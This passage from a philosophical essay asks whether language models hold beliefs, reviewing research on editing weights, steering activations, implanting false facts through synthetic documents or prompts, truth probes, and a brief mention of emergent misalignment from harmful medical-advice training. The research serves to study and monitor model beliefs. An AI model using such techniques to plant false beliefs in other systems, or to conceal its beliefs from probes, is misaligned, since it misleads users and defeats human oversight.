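Tom would be in the same position if he told everyone about his brother but answered "one" when asked how many children his parents had. The edit had made the model's answers inconsistent, but only for some ways of asking about the fact. One explanation is that the model stores several separate facts where a person would hold one. Meng and colleagues accept this, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

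Other edits spread unevenly or to unrelated subjects. When the post's author edited GPT-2 so that cheese came from cow dung instead of cow's milk, the French word "fromage" kept its old associations, although it means the same thing. The answers for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda" sometimes changed, depending on the prompt and on which cheese the edit had named. In a related project, researchers moved the Louvre to Rome, and the model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". A vector that pushes strongly toward "Rome" whenever the Louvre comes up would explain this much better than an inference from the edited belief, because a museum's location isn't evidence of a president's birthplace.

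These are individual examples from very old models, with no success rates, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of failure is. They do show that a model can write a convincing story about a train to Rome while still believing that the tower is in Paris.

### Steering a decoded state

ROME changes weights, so its effects last, and in Chalmers's terms it acts on a standing belief. Steering changes an activation during a single run without changing the weights. It can therefore test whether a network uses the state that a probe has decoded. In his essay, Dennett warns against assuming that it does. Scientists had found an accurate code for wing position in the locust's nerves. When they replaced the signal with a random one, the locust flew just as well, so it apparently did not use the code.

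The Othello network is a clear case of the opposite. Kenneth Li and colleagues changed its activations until their probe classified a chosen square as holding the other colour, then looked at which moves the network predicted. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on c4, a white disc on d4 and nothing on e4. Black can play e4, because this traps the white disc. If the disc on d4 turns black, that line no longer makes e4 legal. The network's predictions mostly changed to fit the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced it, so the network can't have memorised those predictions from games that reached the same board.

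Marks and Tegmark steered language models along a truth direction. They gave a model some statements labelled as true or false, followed by a new statement to label, and shifted the activations for the new statement. The model then tended to label false statements true and true ones false. This result is less specific than the one for Othello, because a large enough shift will change almost any network's output, and here there were only two labels to choose between. With Othello, changing one square has to alter a particular set of moves.

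In both cases, later layers use the state that the probe found, so these probes are not like the locust code. The Othello result would also interest a holist because changing one square affected moves that also depend on other squares. But the rules of the game require this, and a program that stored the 64 squares in separate memory cells would behave the same way.

### Implanting a fact with documents

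Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving a model a false belief. They used 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
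- For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, and Llama trained on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks where the temperature mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had been given a prompt or trained on documents generally used the false temperature. In another case, the inverse cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Direct editing did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

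This comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing, which can only link one short subject to one short object. Slocum and colleagues had to cut each story into single sentences of that form, and longer phrases made the edits less precise. Their result shows that this tool can't implant a complicated story, but it doesn't rule out that another local change to the weights could.

Prompting also failed when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue with them over four turns. Models that had only been prompted with the false fact often gave it up. Those trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it was among the least plausible facts, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. The model trained on an inverse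 cube law applied it to physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that asserted it. Like Mrs T's belief about McKinley, this belief seems to be present for some purposes and absent for others.

A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. The probe therefore did not distinguish beliefs the model kept under argument from beliefs it gave up, which is a problem for using truth probes to identify what a model believes.

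In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. They trained each probe on all the subjects but one and tested it on that one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed every claim in the documents about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. But a difference in how the model represents these falsehoods need not mean that it disbelieves them. The researchers found that one such probe was partly responding to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than web pages do.

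For each fact, such as one about oven temperature, the researchers first described a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and some consequences. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of this description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on the tests of wider integration. In effect, the researchers wired in one belief by wiring in many that fit with it, as Dennett said the neurocryptographer would have to do.

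They also needed the description because, as Quine argued, logic alone doesn't determine which other beliefs a model should give up when one changes. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Any score for "sensible" spread therefore depends partly on the description the researchers chose.

How well the model adopted a false fact also depended on the fact's plausibility. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation. A holist can attribute this to how well the new belief fits with the old ones, although the plausibility score compares only the false answer with the true one and so may mostly reflect how firmly the model held the single belief that was replaced.

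### A pearl around one sentence

The documents included so many related claims that it is hard to know which consequences the model inferred on its own. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to inserting a single sentence. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, always putting the relevant fact in a marked position before each document. They then put a new fact in that position, one the model had never seen documents about.

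A response counted as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 after training with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. The original model scored low partly because, when it did act on a fact, it nearly always said that the prompt had supplied it. So a good part of the improvement came from presenting the fact as ordinary knowledge.

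But the trained model did more than repeat the sentence. Some of its answers cited invented authorities for the false fact and dismissed the true account as out of date. This looks very much like the patient who comes up with Alfonso and his taxi. The beliefs were still weaker than those produced by documents about one particular fact, especially when a user challenged the answer twice. Another test searched the model's middle layers for signs of words such as "false" and "mistaken". It found many in the original model when the input was a false fact, but in the trained model the results for such a fact were much like those for a true one.

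Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it does. This caution is reasonable because a person absorbed in telling a story can also invent supporting details without stopping to think that they are false. The fact is also not stored in the weights, so its effect disappears when someone removes it from the prompt. At most, the model has a general ability to produce claims that fit whatever sentence it receives.

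### When Harry Potter becomes real

Training on documents can also change beliefs unrelated to the documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, asked models whether various people, companies and substances were real or fictional. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real before it trained on documents meant to give it certain unusual habits, and a 55 per cent chance afterwards. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the chance rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

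They thought that the damage came from the order of training. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Researchers usually apply their documents to the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on them instead, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added these changes to the assistant:

grafted weight = assistant's weight + (base weight after the documents − base weight before)

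If a weight goes from 2.0 to 2.5 in the base model and is 1.2 in the assistant, grafting adds the 0.5 increase to the assistant's weight, making it 1.7. In the experiment on unusual habits, grafting reduced the probability for Harry Potter to 25 per cent and for the Tyrell Corporation to 18 per cent.

They repeated the comparison with five false facts. In the table, "separation" is the average probability the model gives that real things are real, minus the average probability it gives that made-up things are real, in percentage points. "Decisiveness" measures how firmly the model prefers one thing to another. A pair scores 0 if the model is equally likely to choose either, 60 if it chooses one 80 per cent of the time, and 100 if it always chooses the same one.

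| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Separation of real from made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, at an earlier stage of training | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted assistant | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful because the two models accept the false facts to nearly the same degree. If accepting these facts caused the confusion about what exists, both models should be about equally confused, but the grafted model lost 6.8 points of separation and the other lost 27.0. Most of the loss must therefore come from how the training changed the weights rather than from what the model came to believe.

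Some reality drift might be a reasonable response to the documents, which often describe invented companies and products as real. A reader who trusted them might become more willing to accept unfamiliar names. This doesn't explain why the model became unsure about Harry Potter or why its preferences became less definite. In one experiment, starting each document with a special tag removed much of the drift. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models probably drifted less.

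In the OLMo-3 family, grafting one set of weight changes worked at every later stage of training that the researchers tested. This also seems to support the idea that a belief is a separate thing that one can move from one mind to another. But these models all descend from the same base and still encode information in similar ways. Adding the same changes to the twin network with reversed signs would not have the same effect. The changes encode the belief only in combination with the surrounding weights. This dependence is a fact about the belief's vehicle and does not settle which theory of content is correct.

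### Causal spread and dependence of content

If editing one belief changes a network's related answers in sensible ways, this shows that the state behind one answer affects the states behind others. Holism about content is the further claim that what a state is about depends on those other states. A change in one belief can weaken another without changing what either is about, as with Clouseau's doubt about the hotel.

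An atomist can explain these experiments without assuming that any content changed. On this view, the model's vectors for the Eiffel Tower are about that tower because they were learned from texts by people who had seen it or read about it. The edit changes where the model places the tower, and later layers combine the new location with information about trains to produce a journey to Rome. Calling that journey a sensible consequence even assumes that "Eiffel Tower" still refers to what the edit was about. The atomist can say the same about the documents on baking. They gave the model many beliefs because evidence would soon contradict an isolated odd belief about cakes, and related beliefs help it survive.

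A holist can answer that this takes for granted what makes the state a belief about the tower. If the model put the "Eiffel Tower" in Rome but also took it to be a river, a dessert and a prime number, nobody would say that it had a false belief about the tower's location. ROME's design seems to reflect some of this concern. It penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", which preserves what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be while the edit changes its location. This fits molecularism better than any stronger holism, because the penalty protects one small group of predictions and lets the rest change. But the penalty is an engineering device, and its usefulness doesn't show that the protected predictions fix the belief's content.

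Sensible spread is still some evidence for holism. If having a belief requires having others that interact with it, then changing it should affect them, and a clear case of a belief whose change affected no others would be a problem for holists. But atomists who give beliefs a causal role expect nearly the same spread. Suppose sensible spread has a probability of 0.9 if holism is true and 0.8 if atomism is true. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of holism only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

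To separate the two views, researchers could erase progressively more information about brothers, parents and cities from several versions of one model, then add the weight changes for a false fact about Tom's brother to each version. With enough erased, the model would probably output the sentence but infer nothing from it. Holists would say that the content was gone. Atomists could reply that the content was still there and the model had lost only the means to use it, as in the narrow causal account of Mrs T.

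## Behavioural evidence and its conflicts with probes

An interpretivist would judge whether an edited model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by looking at how it behaves in many situations. A model with this belief should place the tower in Rome however a user words the question and whatever task it is working on. It should infer that Paris has lost a landmark. Good evidence, such as a new photograph of the tower beside the Seine, should make it reconsider, but a user who merely sounds doubtful should not. If it plans a trip to the tower, it should look for flights to Rome.

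Stable answers are the easiest of these to test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's criterion that a model behaviourally believes P if it consistently outputs P or something similar when asked directly about P. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, using only questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow dataset often did.

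Repeating an answer is weak evidence of belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model can answer a question with perfect consistency and then change its answer after mild interference from the surrounding text. Answers were more likely to survive this interference when the model also answered consistently about neighbouring facts. Holists and atomists can both accept this result.

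### Which belief gives way

Revision is harder to test, since logic alone doesn't dictate which belief to give up. Quine thought we usually protect central beliefs, such as general laws, and revise something less important. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed there was another planet, which turned out to be Neptune.

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. They assembled 1,709 observations that conflict with a general fact, such as a young amphibian living on land rather than in water. In one task, the model chose whether the better explanation was that young amphibians don't live in water or that local conditions, such as the food supply, had brought this one ashore. In another, it chose whether to revise the general fact or a statement that there were no such special conditions.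 GPT-4 protected the general fact 79.5 per cent of the time when choosing an explanation, but only 15.6 per cent when choosing a statement to revise and 32.5 per cent when drawing its own conclusion.

Kim and Thorne also gave 100 questions to each of ten people, five per task. All five who explained the observations protected the general fact more than half the time, as did three of the five who revised statements. The other two still protected it more often than the language models did.

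These models are long out of date, and the revision task was awkward, since a model could keep the general fact only by choosing to revise a denial such as "there are no unusual predators". In some cases the models were also right to give up the general fact. If somebody has observed magnetic cardboard, then cardboard is not always nonmagnetic. An interpretivist should still be troubled that two ways of posing nearly the same choice produced opposite results. The study also concerns Quine's holism about evidence, not holism about content. A model could revise all the wrong beliefs and still have beliefs with definite contents.

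Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models harder on a few central claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the earth isn't flat. Each conversation contained 20 challenges, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself. They ran every conversation five times with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The newer models better resisted appeals to friendship and trust, but all of them gave way in at least one conversation, often after conceding that their knowledge was only statistics from training data.

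This test is very strict, because a model failed if it lapsed in even one of 20 × 5 = 100 answers, and suspending judgment counted as a lapse. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of lapsing at each answer would fail about 87 per cent of the time. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test any people. A philosophy student who admits, after an hour of sceptical arguments, that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 still believes it, and she still relies on it when she checks her change.

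Another drawback of questions with a right answer is that a model able to solve the problem afresh each time will give the same answer without keeping any belief in between. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions on which any option the model picks is correct. They then checked whether the model's belief stayed consistent as the conversation grew. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical mistakes.

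*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game for a similar purpose. The model is asked to secretly pick one number from a set and answer questions about it, while a checker looks for contradictions. But a model could pass this check without having picked a number, as long as at least one number in the set fits all its answers. A representationalist would therefore still want to know whether the model had a number in mind from the start, while an interpretivist may be satisfied that its answers are consistent.

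### Choices and the reasons given for them

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared what models chose with the reasons they gave. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to the choices:

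log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is A's advantage over B on attribute i, from −2 to 2, and βᵢ is that attribute's weight, inferred from the model's past choices. Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on durability, and the drugs tie on adherence. The contributions of 1.5, −1.0 and 1.2 add up to 1.7, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.85 that the model picks A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour. If the model picks A and names durability as its reason, the stated reason differs from the inferred one.

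Across drugs, public policies and software, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems. The stated reason matched the inferred one only 61.0 per cent of the time. In some of the mismatches, as in this example, the top two contributions were nearly equal. The stated and inferred reasons differed in 42.0 per cent of cases when those contributions were closest, and in 11.0 per cent when they were furthest apart. But Freedman and Toni also examined 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from the problem. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0 per cent of the time.

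The models were therefore often wrong about why they chose a drug, so an interpretivist shouldn't give a model's account of itself more weight than its choices. These errors don't show that the models had no beliefs about the drugs, since people misreport their reasons too.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretivist idea more directly. For each of 500 patients, they asked a model 16 questions that all depended on whether the patient had kidney disease. Three were about how likely the disease was, and the rest required decisions under various costs or payoffs. For example, if p is the probability that the patient is ill, a bet that gains nine points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. In other questions, they stated that threshold outright or said that missing a case was nine times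 as bad as a false alarm. They did the same for forecasts of social science experiments and for Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Estimating two numbers per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often acted only at a higher probability when the question was worded as a bet.

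This is the best behavioural evidence so far that a capable model's decisions follow something like a degree of belief. But all 16 questions about a patient concern one proposition, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model has the beliefs about kidneys, blood and illness that Davidson would require before saying it has a belief about kidney disease.

### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

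A probe may classify a proposition p as true or false, and the model may behave as if p is true or false. The table shows what each kind of philosopher would normally conclude in each case, assuming a representationalist has some reason to trust the probe.

| | Model behaves as if p | Model behaves as if not-p |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe output: p is true** | Interpretivist: it believes p. Representationalist: it believes p, if the state also guides the behaviour. | Interpretivist: it believes not-p. Representationalist: it may believe p and conceal it or fail to act on it. |
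| **Probe output: p is false** | Interpretivist: it believes p. Representationalist: it may believe not-p and be pretending, or the probe may be wrong. | Interpretivist: it believes not-p. Representationalist: it believes not-p, if the state also guides the behaviour. |

Role-play is an obvious source of disagreement between behaviour and probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then testing it on false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through the "luminiferous aether". The researchers scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then objected that many experts disagreed. Separately, they checked whether the model used the claim in later reasoning.

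| Training | Rise in probe score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers a different kind of falsehood. Training on bad medical advice can make a model malicious on many other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The rise of 0.28 was measured on false statements about historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.

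The model in the first row spoke as the character almost perfectly, which, taken alone, would place it in the lower left cell of the earlier table. But it usually abandoned the character's false claims after one objection, often while staying in character. An interpretivist who considers all this behaviour will conclude, as a representationalist would, that the model was acting. The probe conflicted with a single assertion, and the conflict mostly disappears when we consider more of the model's behaviour.

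Open Character Training produces a harder case. The model defended the character's false claims about as often as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but its probe scores rose less than half as much. An interpretivist has good reason to say that the model came to believe at least some of the claims. A representationalist could say that the training changed what the model defends more than what it takes to be true. The measurements don't settle which view is right, partly because the truth direction rotated a long way during training. Plausible falsehoods can also score near the middle of the scale (they averaged 0.43 after the simplest training), so classifying each score as "true" or "false" exaggerates the disagreement.

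The misaligned model seems to fit the upper left cell better, but its behaviour may not be stable. Narrowly trained models often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, so a model that defends a claim once may not have a settled belief in it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports cases of the opposite kind, in which the decoded information is accurate but the model's behaviour doesn't follow it. In one game, a model and an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions, and the opponent followed a hidden strategy. Probes on the model's activations estimated hidden facts like this one more accurately than the model's own reports in four of five comparisons. If the model had always chosen the best reply to the decoded strategy, it would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games. When the researchers pushed the activations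 toward another strategy, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the opponent's real strategy, so the probes recovered the best estimate they could extract from the activations, whether or not the model had settled on that estimate. The results therefore don't establish that the models knew how their opponents played but failed to act on it. Sobotka and colleagues also say that these "beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. Steering had only a weak effect, which suggests that the probed state plays only a small part in choosing actions, and for a representationalist a belief needs a causal role. The interpretivist doesn't get a clear answer either, because the models' play followed their stated estimates no better than the probed ones.

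### Belief and acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes are too coarse to identify beliefs even when they work well. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Someone budgeting for a new roof may plan as if every material will cost the highest likely price, while believing that most will be cheaper. If asked to bet on the price of tiles, they would rely on the belief.

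An accepted proposition could meet the four standards for a belief-like state, since it can be true, fit with other accepted propositions, guide action and come up in many subjects. According to Friedman and Duede, belief differs from acceptance in that it responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on plain true and false sentences wasn't designed to detect this difference.

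The same problem arises for fragmented beliefs, which a person has in some contexts but not others. The model that accepted an inverse cube law of gravity in some tasks but not in others might have a belief of this kind. Applying a probe to one sentence would give a single answer and miss the variation across tasks.

These objections apply to a probe used in only one context. Researchers can also use a probe across many contexts, keeping the evidence fixed while changing the stakes. If raising the stakes changes what the model decides but not the probe's output, the model may be accepting a proposition that it doesn't believe. The role-playing results look somewhat similar, because the simplest training changed what the model asserted but barely changed the probe's output.

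Comparing a probe's scores across contexts is difficult, though, because a change may come from the format. Putting a sentence into a chat format shifts the scores, and in some middle layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted sentences. Behavioural tests can sometimes avoid this problem. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, one number predicted a capable model's choices under many different payoffs, as we would expect of a belief but not of an acceptance that changes with the stakes.

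### The case for looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue instead for emphasising internal evidence. They say we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers can record every activation in an open model, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with all the neurons in a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also turned to internal states, because the usual tests of human belief work badly on models.

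Researchers with access to every number in a network still don't have complete access to what the numbers represent, since they have to choose the labels for their probes. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think internal evidence is enough in any case, because they hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy several leading theories of representation. For example, the models' internal states carry information about the world and affect their output, and the relations among their representations of colours resemble the relations among the colours. But they find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive. They therefore disagree with Friedman and Duede mainly about which kind of evidence researchers most need now.

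Their argument first circulated in 2024, and there is much more behavioural evidence now. Models now work as agents that take actions, see the results and decide what to do next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes models that repeatedly proposed batches of experiments and received the results. A second language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the original models thought each option was to be part of the best solution. The researchers separately estimated these probabilities from the experiments the models proposed. The two estimates agreed well, and both showed the models overreacting to new data.

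A record of this kind contains evidence, a change of view and a choice that involves a sacrifice, much as a record of a human scientist would. It also weakens the objection that a model's behaviour is only conversation. But the reasoning and the choice appear in the same text, and a model trained to continue text tends to make them consistent.

Observing more behaviour can also make it unclear whether a belief belongs to the model in general or only to the model in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times, giving a probability at the end each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. An interpretivist should therefore often ascribe a belief to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. A probe on activations is well suited to this, because it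 reads the model's state in one conversation.

### More than one interpretation

Even a complete record of behaviour may fit several interpretations. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist whose informant says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the meaning of the answer depends on how the linguist translates "same", and a different translation of "same" can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

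Davidson accepted some of this indeterminacy but thought it was mostly harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the problem to Chalmers's aim of logging an AI system's thoughts. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a system equally well, no unique log exists, and what a log contains will depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find strict constraints that single out one interpretation.

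Smolin and Wilder's kidney patients provide a concrete example. Suppose a model orders a test whenever

p/(1 − p) × r > 1

where p is the probability of disease and r is how many times worse it is to miss a case than to order a needless test. One interpreter says that the model gives a certain patient a 20 per cent chance of disease and sets r at 9. The left side is then 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, so the model orders the test. Another interpreter divides the odds by five for every patient, which makes this patient's chance about 4.8 per cent, and sets r at 45. The left side is 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 again. The two interpretations predict the same decision for every patient.

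Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by assuming that, on average, the probability a model reports is its degree of belief. The assumption is sensible, but the decisions alone don't establish it. The difference matters more than a change of temperature scale would, because a doctor would want to know whether the model's degree of belief is 20 per cent or less than 5.

A probe trained on the patients' diagnoses can't distinguish between these interpretations. If a fifth of the patients with similar activations turn out to be ill, a well-trained probe will output about 0.2 whichever interpreter is right. Probes are even less help with Quine's example, because a probe for rabbits and a probe for undetached rabbit parts would be trained on identical labels and would therefore be the same probe.

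Probes do better when the competing descriptions differ in what the network has to compute. With the Othello network, for example, descriptions in terms of "black" and "mine" fit the same legal moves, but a linear probe could read "mine" far more accurately. Friedman and Duede treat this sensitivity to labels as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. The difference in accuracy is also a reason to prefer one description when both fit the behaviour.

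How much this reason counts depends on one's theory of belief. For a representationalist, the form in which a network stores information can be evidence about what its states represent. An interpretivist who considers only behaviour will say that the probe result shows how the network works, and that both descriptions of its beliefs remain equally good. The conference abstract describes a broader interpretivism, on which the best interpretation must make sense of a system's internal organization as well as its behaviour. This kind of interpretivist can use the Othello result to choose between the two descriptions, but not to choose between beliefs about rabbits and beliefs about undetached rabbit parts.

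## Three readings: probes refute holism, presuppose it, or measure something else

A linear probe can classify, from a single vector and with about 99 per cent accuracy, whether the disc on the Othello square c4 belongs to the player about to move. An atomist could say that this refutes holism, because the probe identified a content without reference to any other attitude. A holist could answer that the probe presupposes holism, because nobody could have worked out what the vector meant without comparing it with many others. Someone who doubts that an Othello network has beliefs could say that the probe measures something else, so the result has no bearing on holism about belief. Each argument needs at least one premise that the experiments don't supply.

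### The argument that probes refute holism

The refutation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state has its content because of what it carries information about.
2. An accurate probe for p finds a state that carries information about p.
3. A state can carry information about p whether or not the system has any other attitudes.
4. So a state can have the content p without any other attitudes, and holism is false.

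The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a version of premise 1. On Dretske's definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein apply to probes, a state s carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1

Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the circumstances, there would be no smoke without one. A probe that gets one square in a hundred wrong doesn't show that a state meets this standard, but other theorists require only that the state make p more probable.

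This definition is too broad to determine the content of a belief. Whenever p entails q, q is at least as probable as p, so a state that carries the information that p also carries the information that q. For example, the beliefs that my disc is on c4, that c4 isn't empty, and that somebody has already played there would be three different beliefs, but a vector that carries the first piece of information also carries the other two.

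The definition also makes it hard to see how a state could ever be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. Fodor's solution was that the state means "fly" if bees set it off only because flies do, while flies would set it off even if bees didn't.

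Chalmers describes a direction in the activation space of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, that responds to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes to other bridges. On Fodor's theory, the direction can still mean the Golden Gate Bridge if its response to other bridges depends on its response to that one. We can't determine from a probe's accuracy whether this dependence exists.

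Many theorists now appeal to function instead. According to Millière and Buckner, a state's content depends on what evolution (or training, in a neural network) selected it to respond to and guide. They cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences can select internal states for factual accuracy, which would make those states represent the world and not just text. An atomist can accept this, since the state gets its content from its history rather than from other states. But premise 2 must then also change, because an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that training selected the state to carry it.

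A holist may object to premise 3 on the grounds that the vector carries information about c4 only because the rest of the network has computed which discs have flipped. Fodor had a good reply to objections of this kind. An astronomer needs a telescope and a lot of theory to tell when a star is in view. For Fodor, the theory matters only because it makes thoughts about stars occur when there are stars, and any other theory with the same effect would do. The lower layers of a network could likewise be the means by which a vector carries information, without being part of what the vector means.

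With these repairs, the argument is a respectable case for atomism, but it depends almost entirely on the theory of content. Someone who rejects that theory has no reason to accept the conclusion, however accurate the probe is.

### Detecting a content and having one

The refutation is appealing partly because of a simpler idea, that the probe receives only one vector, so whatever it reads must be in that vector.

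A banknote counter shows what is wrong with this. It examines one note at a time and identifies it by its size, print and magnetic ink, but the note's value depends on laws, a central bank and people's willingness to accept it. On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. A counter would have read such a note the same way an hour before midnight and an hour after. Counters normally get the value right because the institutions stay the same from one note to the next. Similarly, a probe may succeed because the model's weights stay the same from one test sentence to the next.

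Even atomists have to deny that a vector has its content all by itself. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different substance, XYZ, fills its rivers and seas. Its inhabitants call this substance "water", but their word refers to XYZ. Suppose they had written the same books and web pages as we have, word for word, and trained a language model on them in the same way. That model would have the same weights as ours, and any probe would give the same outputs for both. If content depends on causal links to the world, as Fodor thought, our model represents water and theirs represents XYZ, even though their vectors are the same. Fodor and the holists disagree about what else a vector's content depends on.

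Chalmers holds that there is also "narrow" content, which depends only on a system's internal states and which the two models would share. But narrow content may well depend on more of those states than the one vector that the probe receives.

The banknote example doesn't support holism either. A kitchen scale also weighs one object at a time, and a bag of flour would have the same mass if there were no other bags. Holists think that content is more like the value of a banknote and atomists think that it is more like mass, but both should expect a good detector to work.

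### An isolated proposition

A system that believed one proposition and nothing related to it would refute holism. Systems that carry information about a single proposition are easy to find. Some pistols have a small lever that rises when there is a cartridge in the chamber, so that the owner can feel in the dark whether the gun is loaded. The lever carries this information about as reliably as a simple device can, and a manufacturer could connect it to a lock on the trigger so that the information controlled something. If information and use were enough for belief, the pistol would believe that it was loaded, and Davidson's own example would be a counterexample to his holism.

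Nobody would call this a belief. We might be more tempted to if the device also tracked who was in the house, whether they had handled a gun before and what bullets do to people, and used all this to control when it sounded an alarm. But every addition that makes the word "belief" more natural gives the device another state related to the gun's being loaded, as Davidson would expect.

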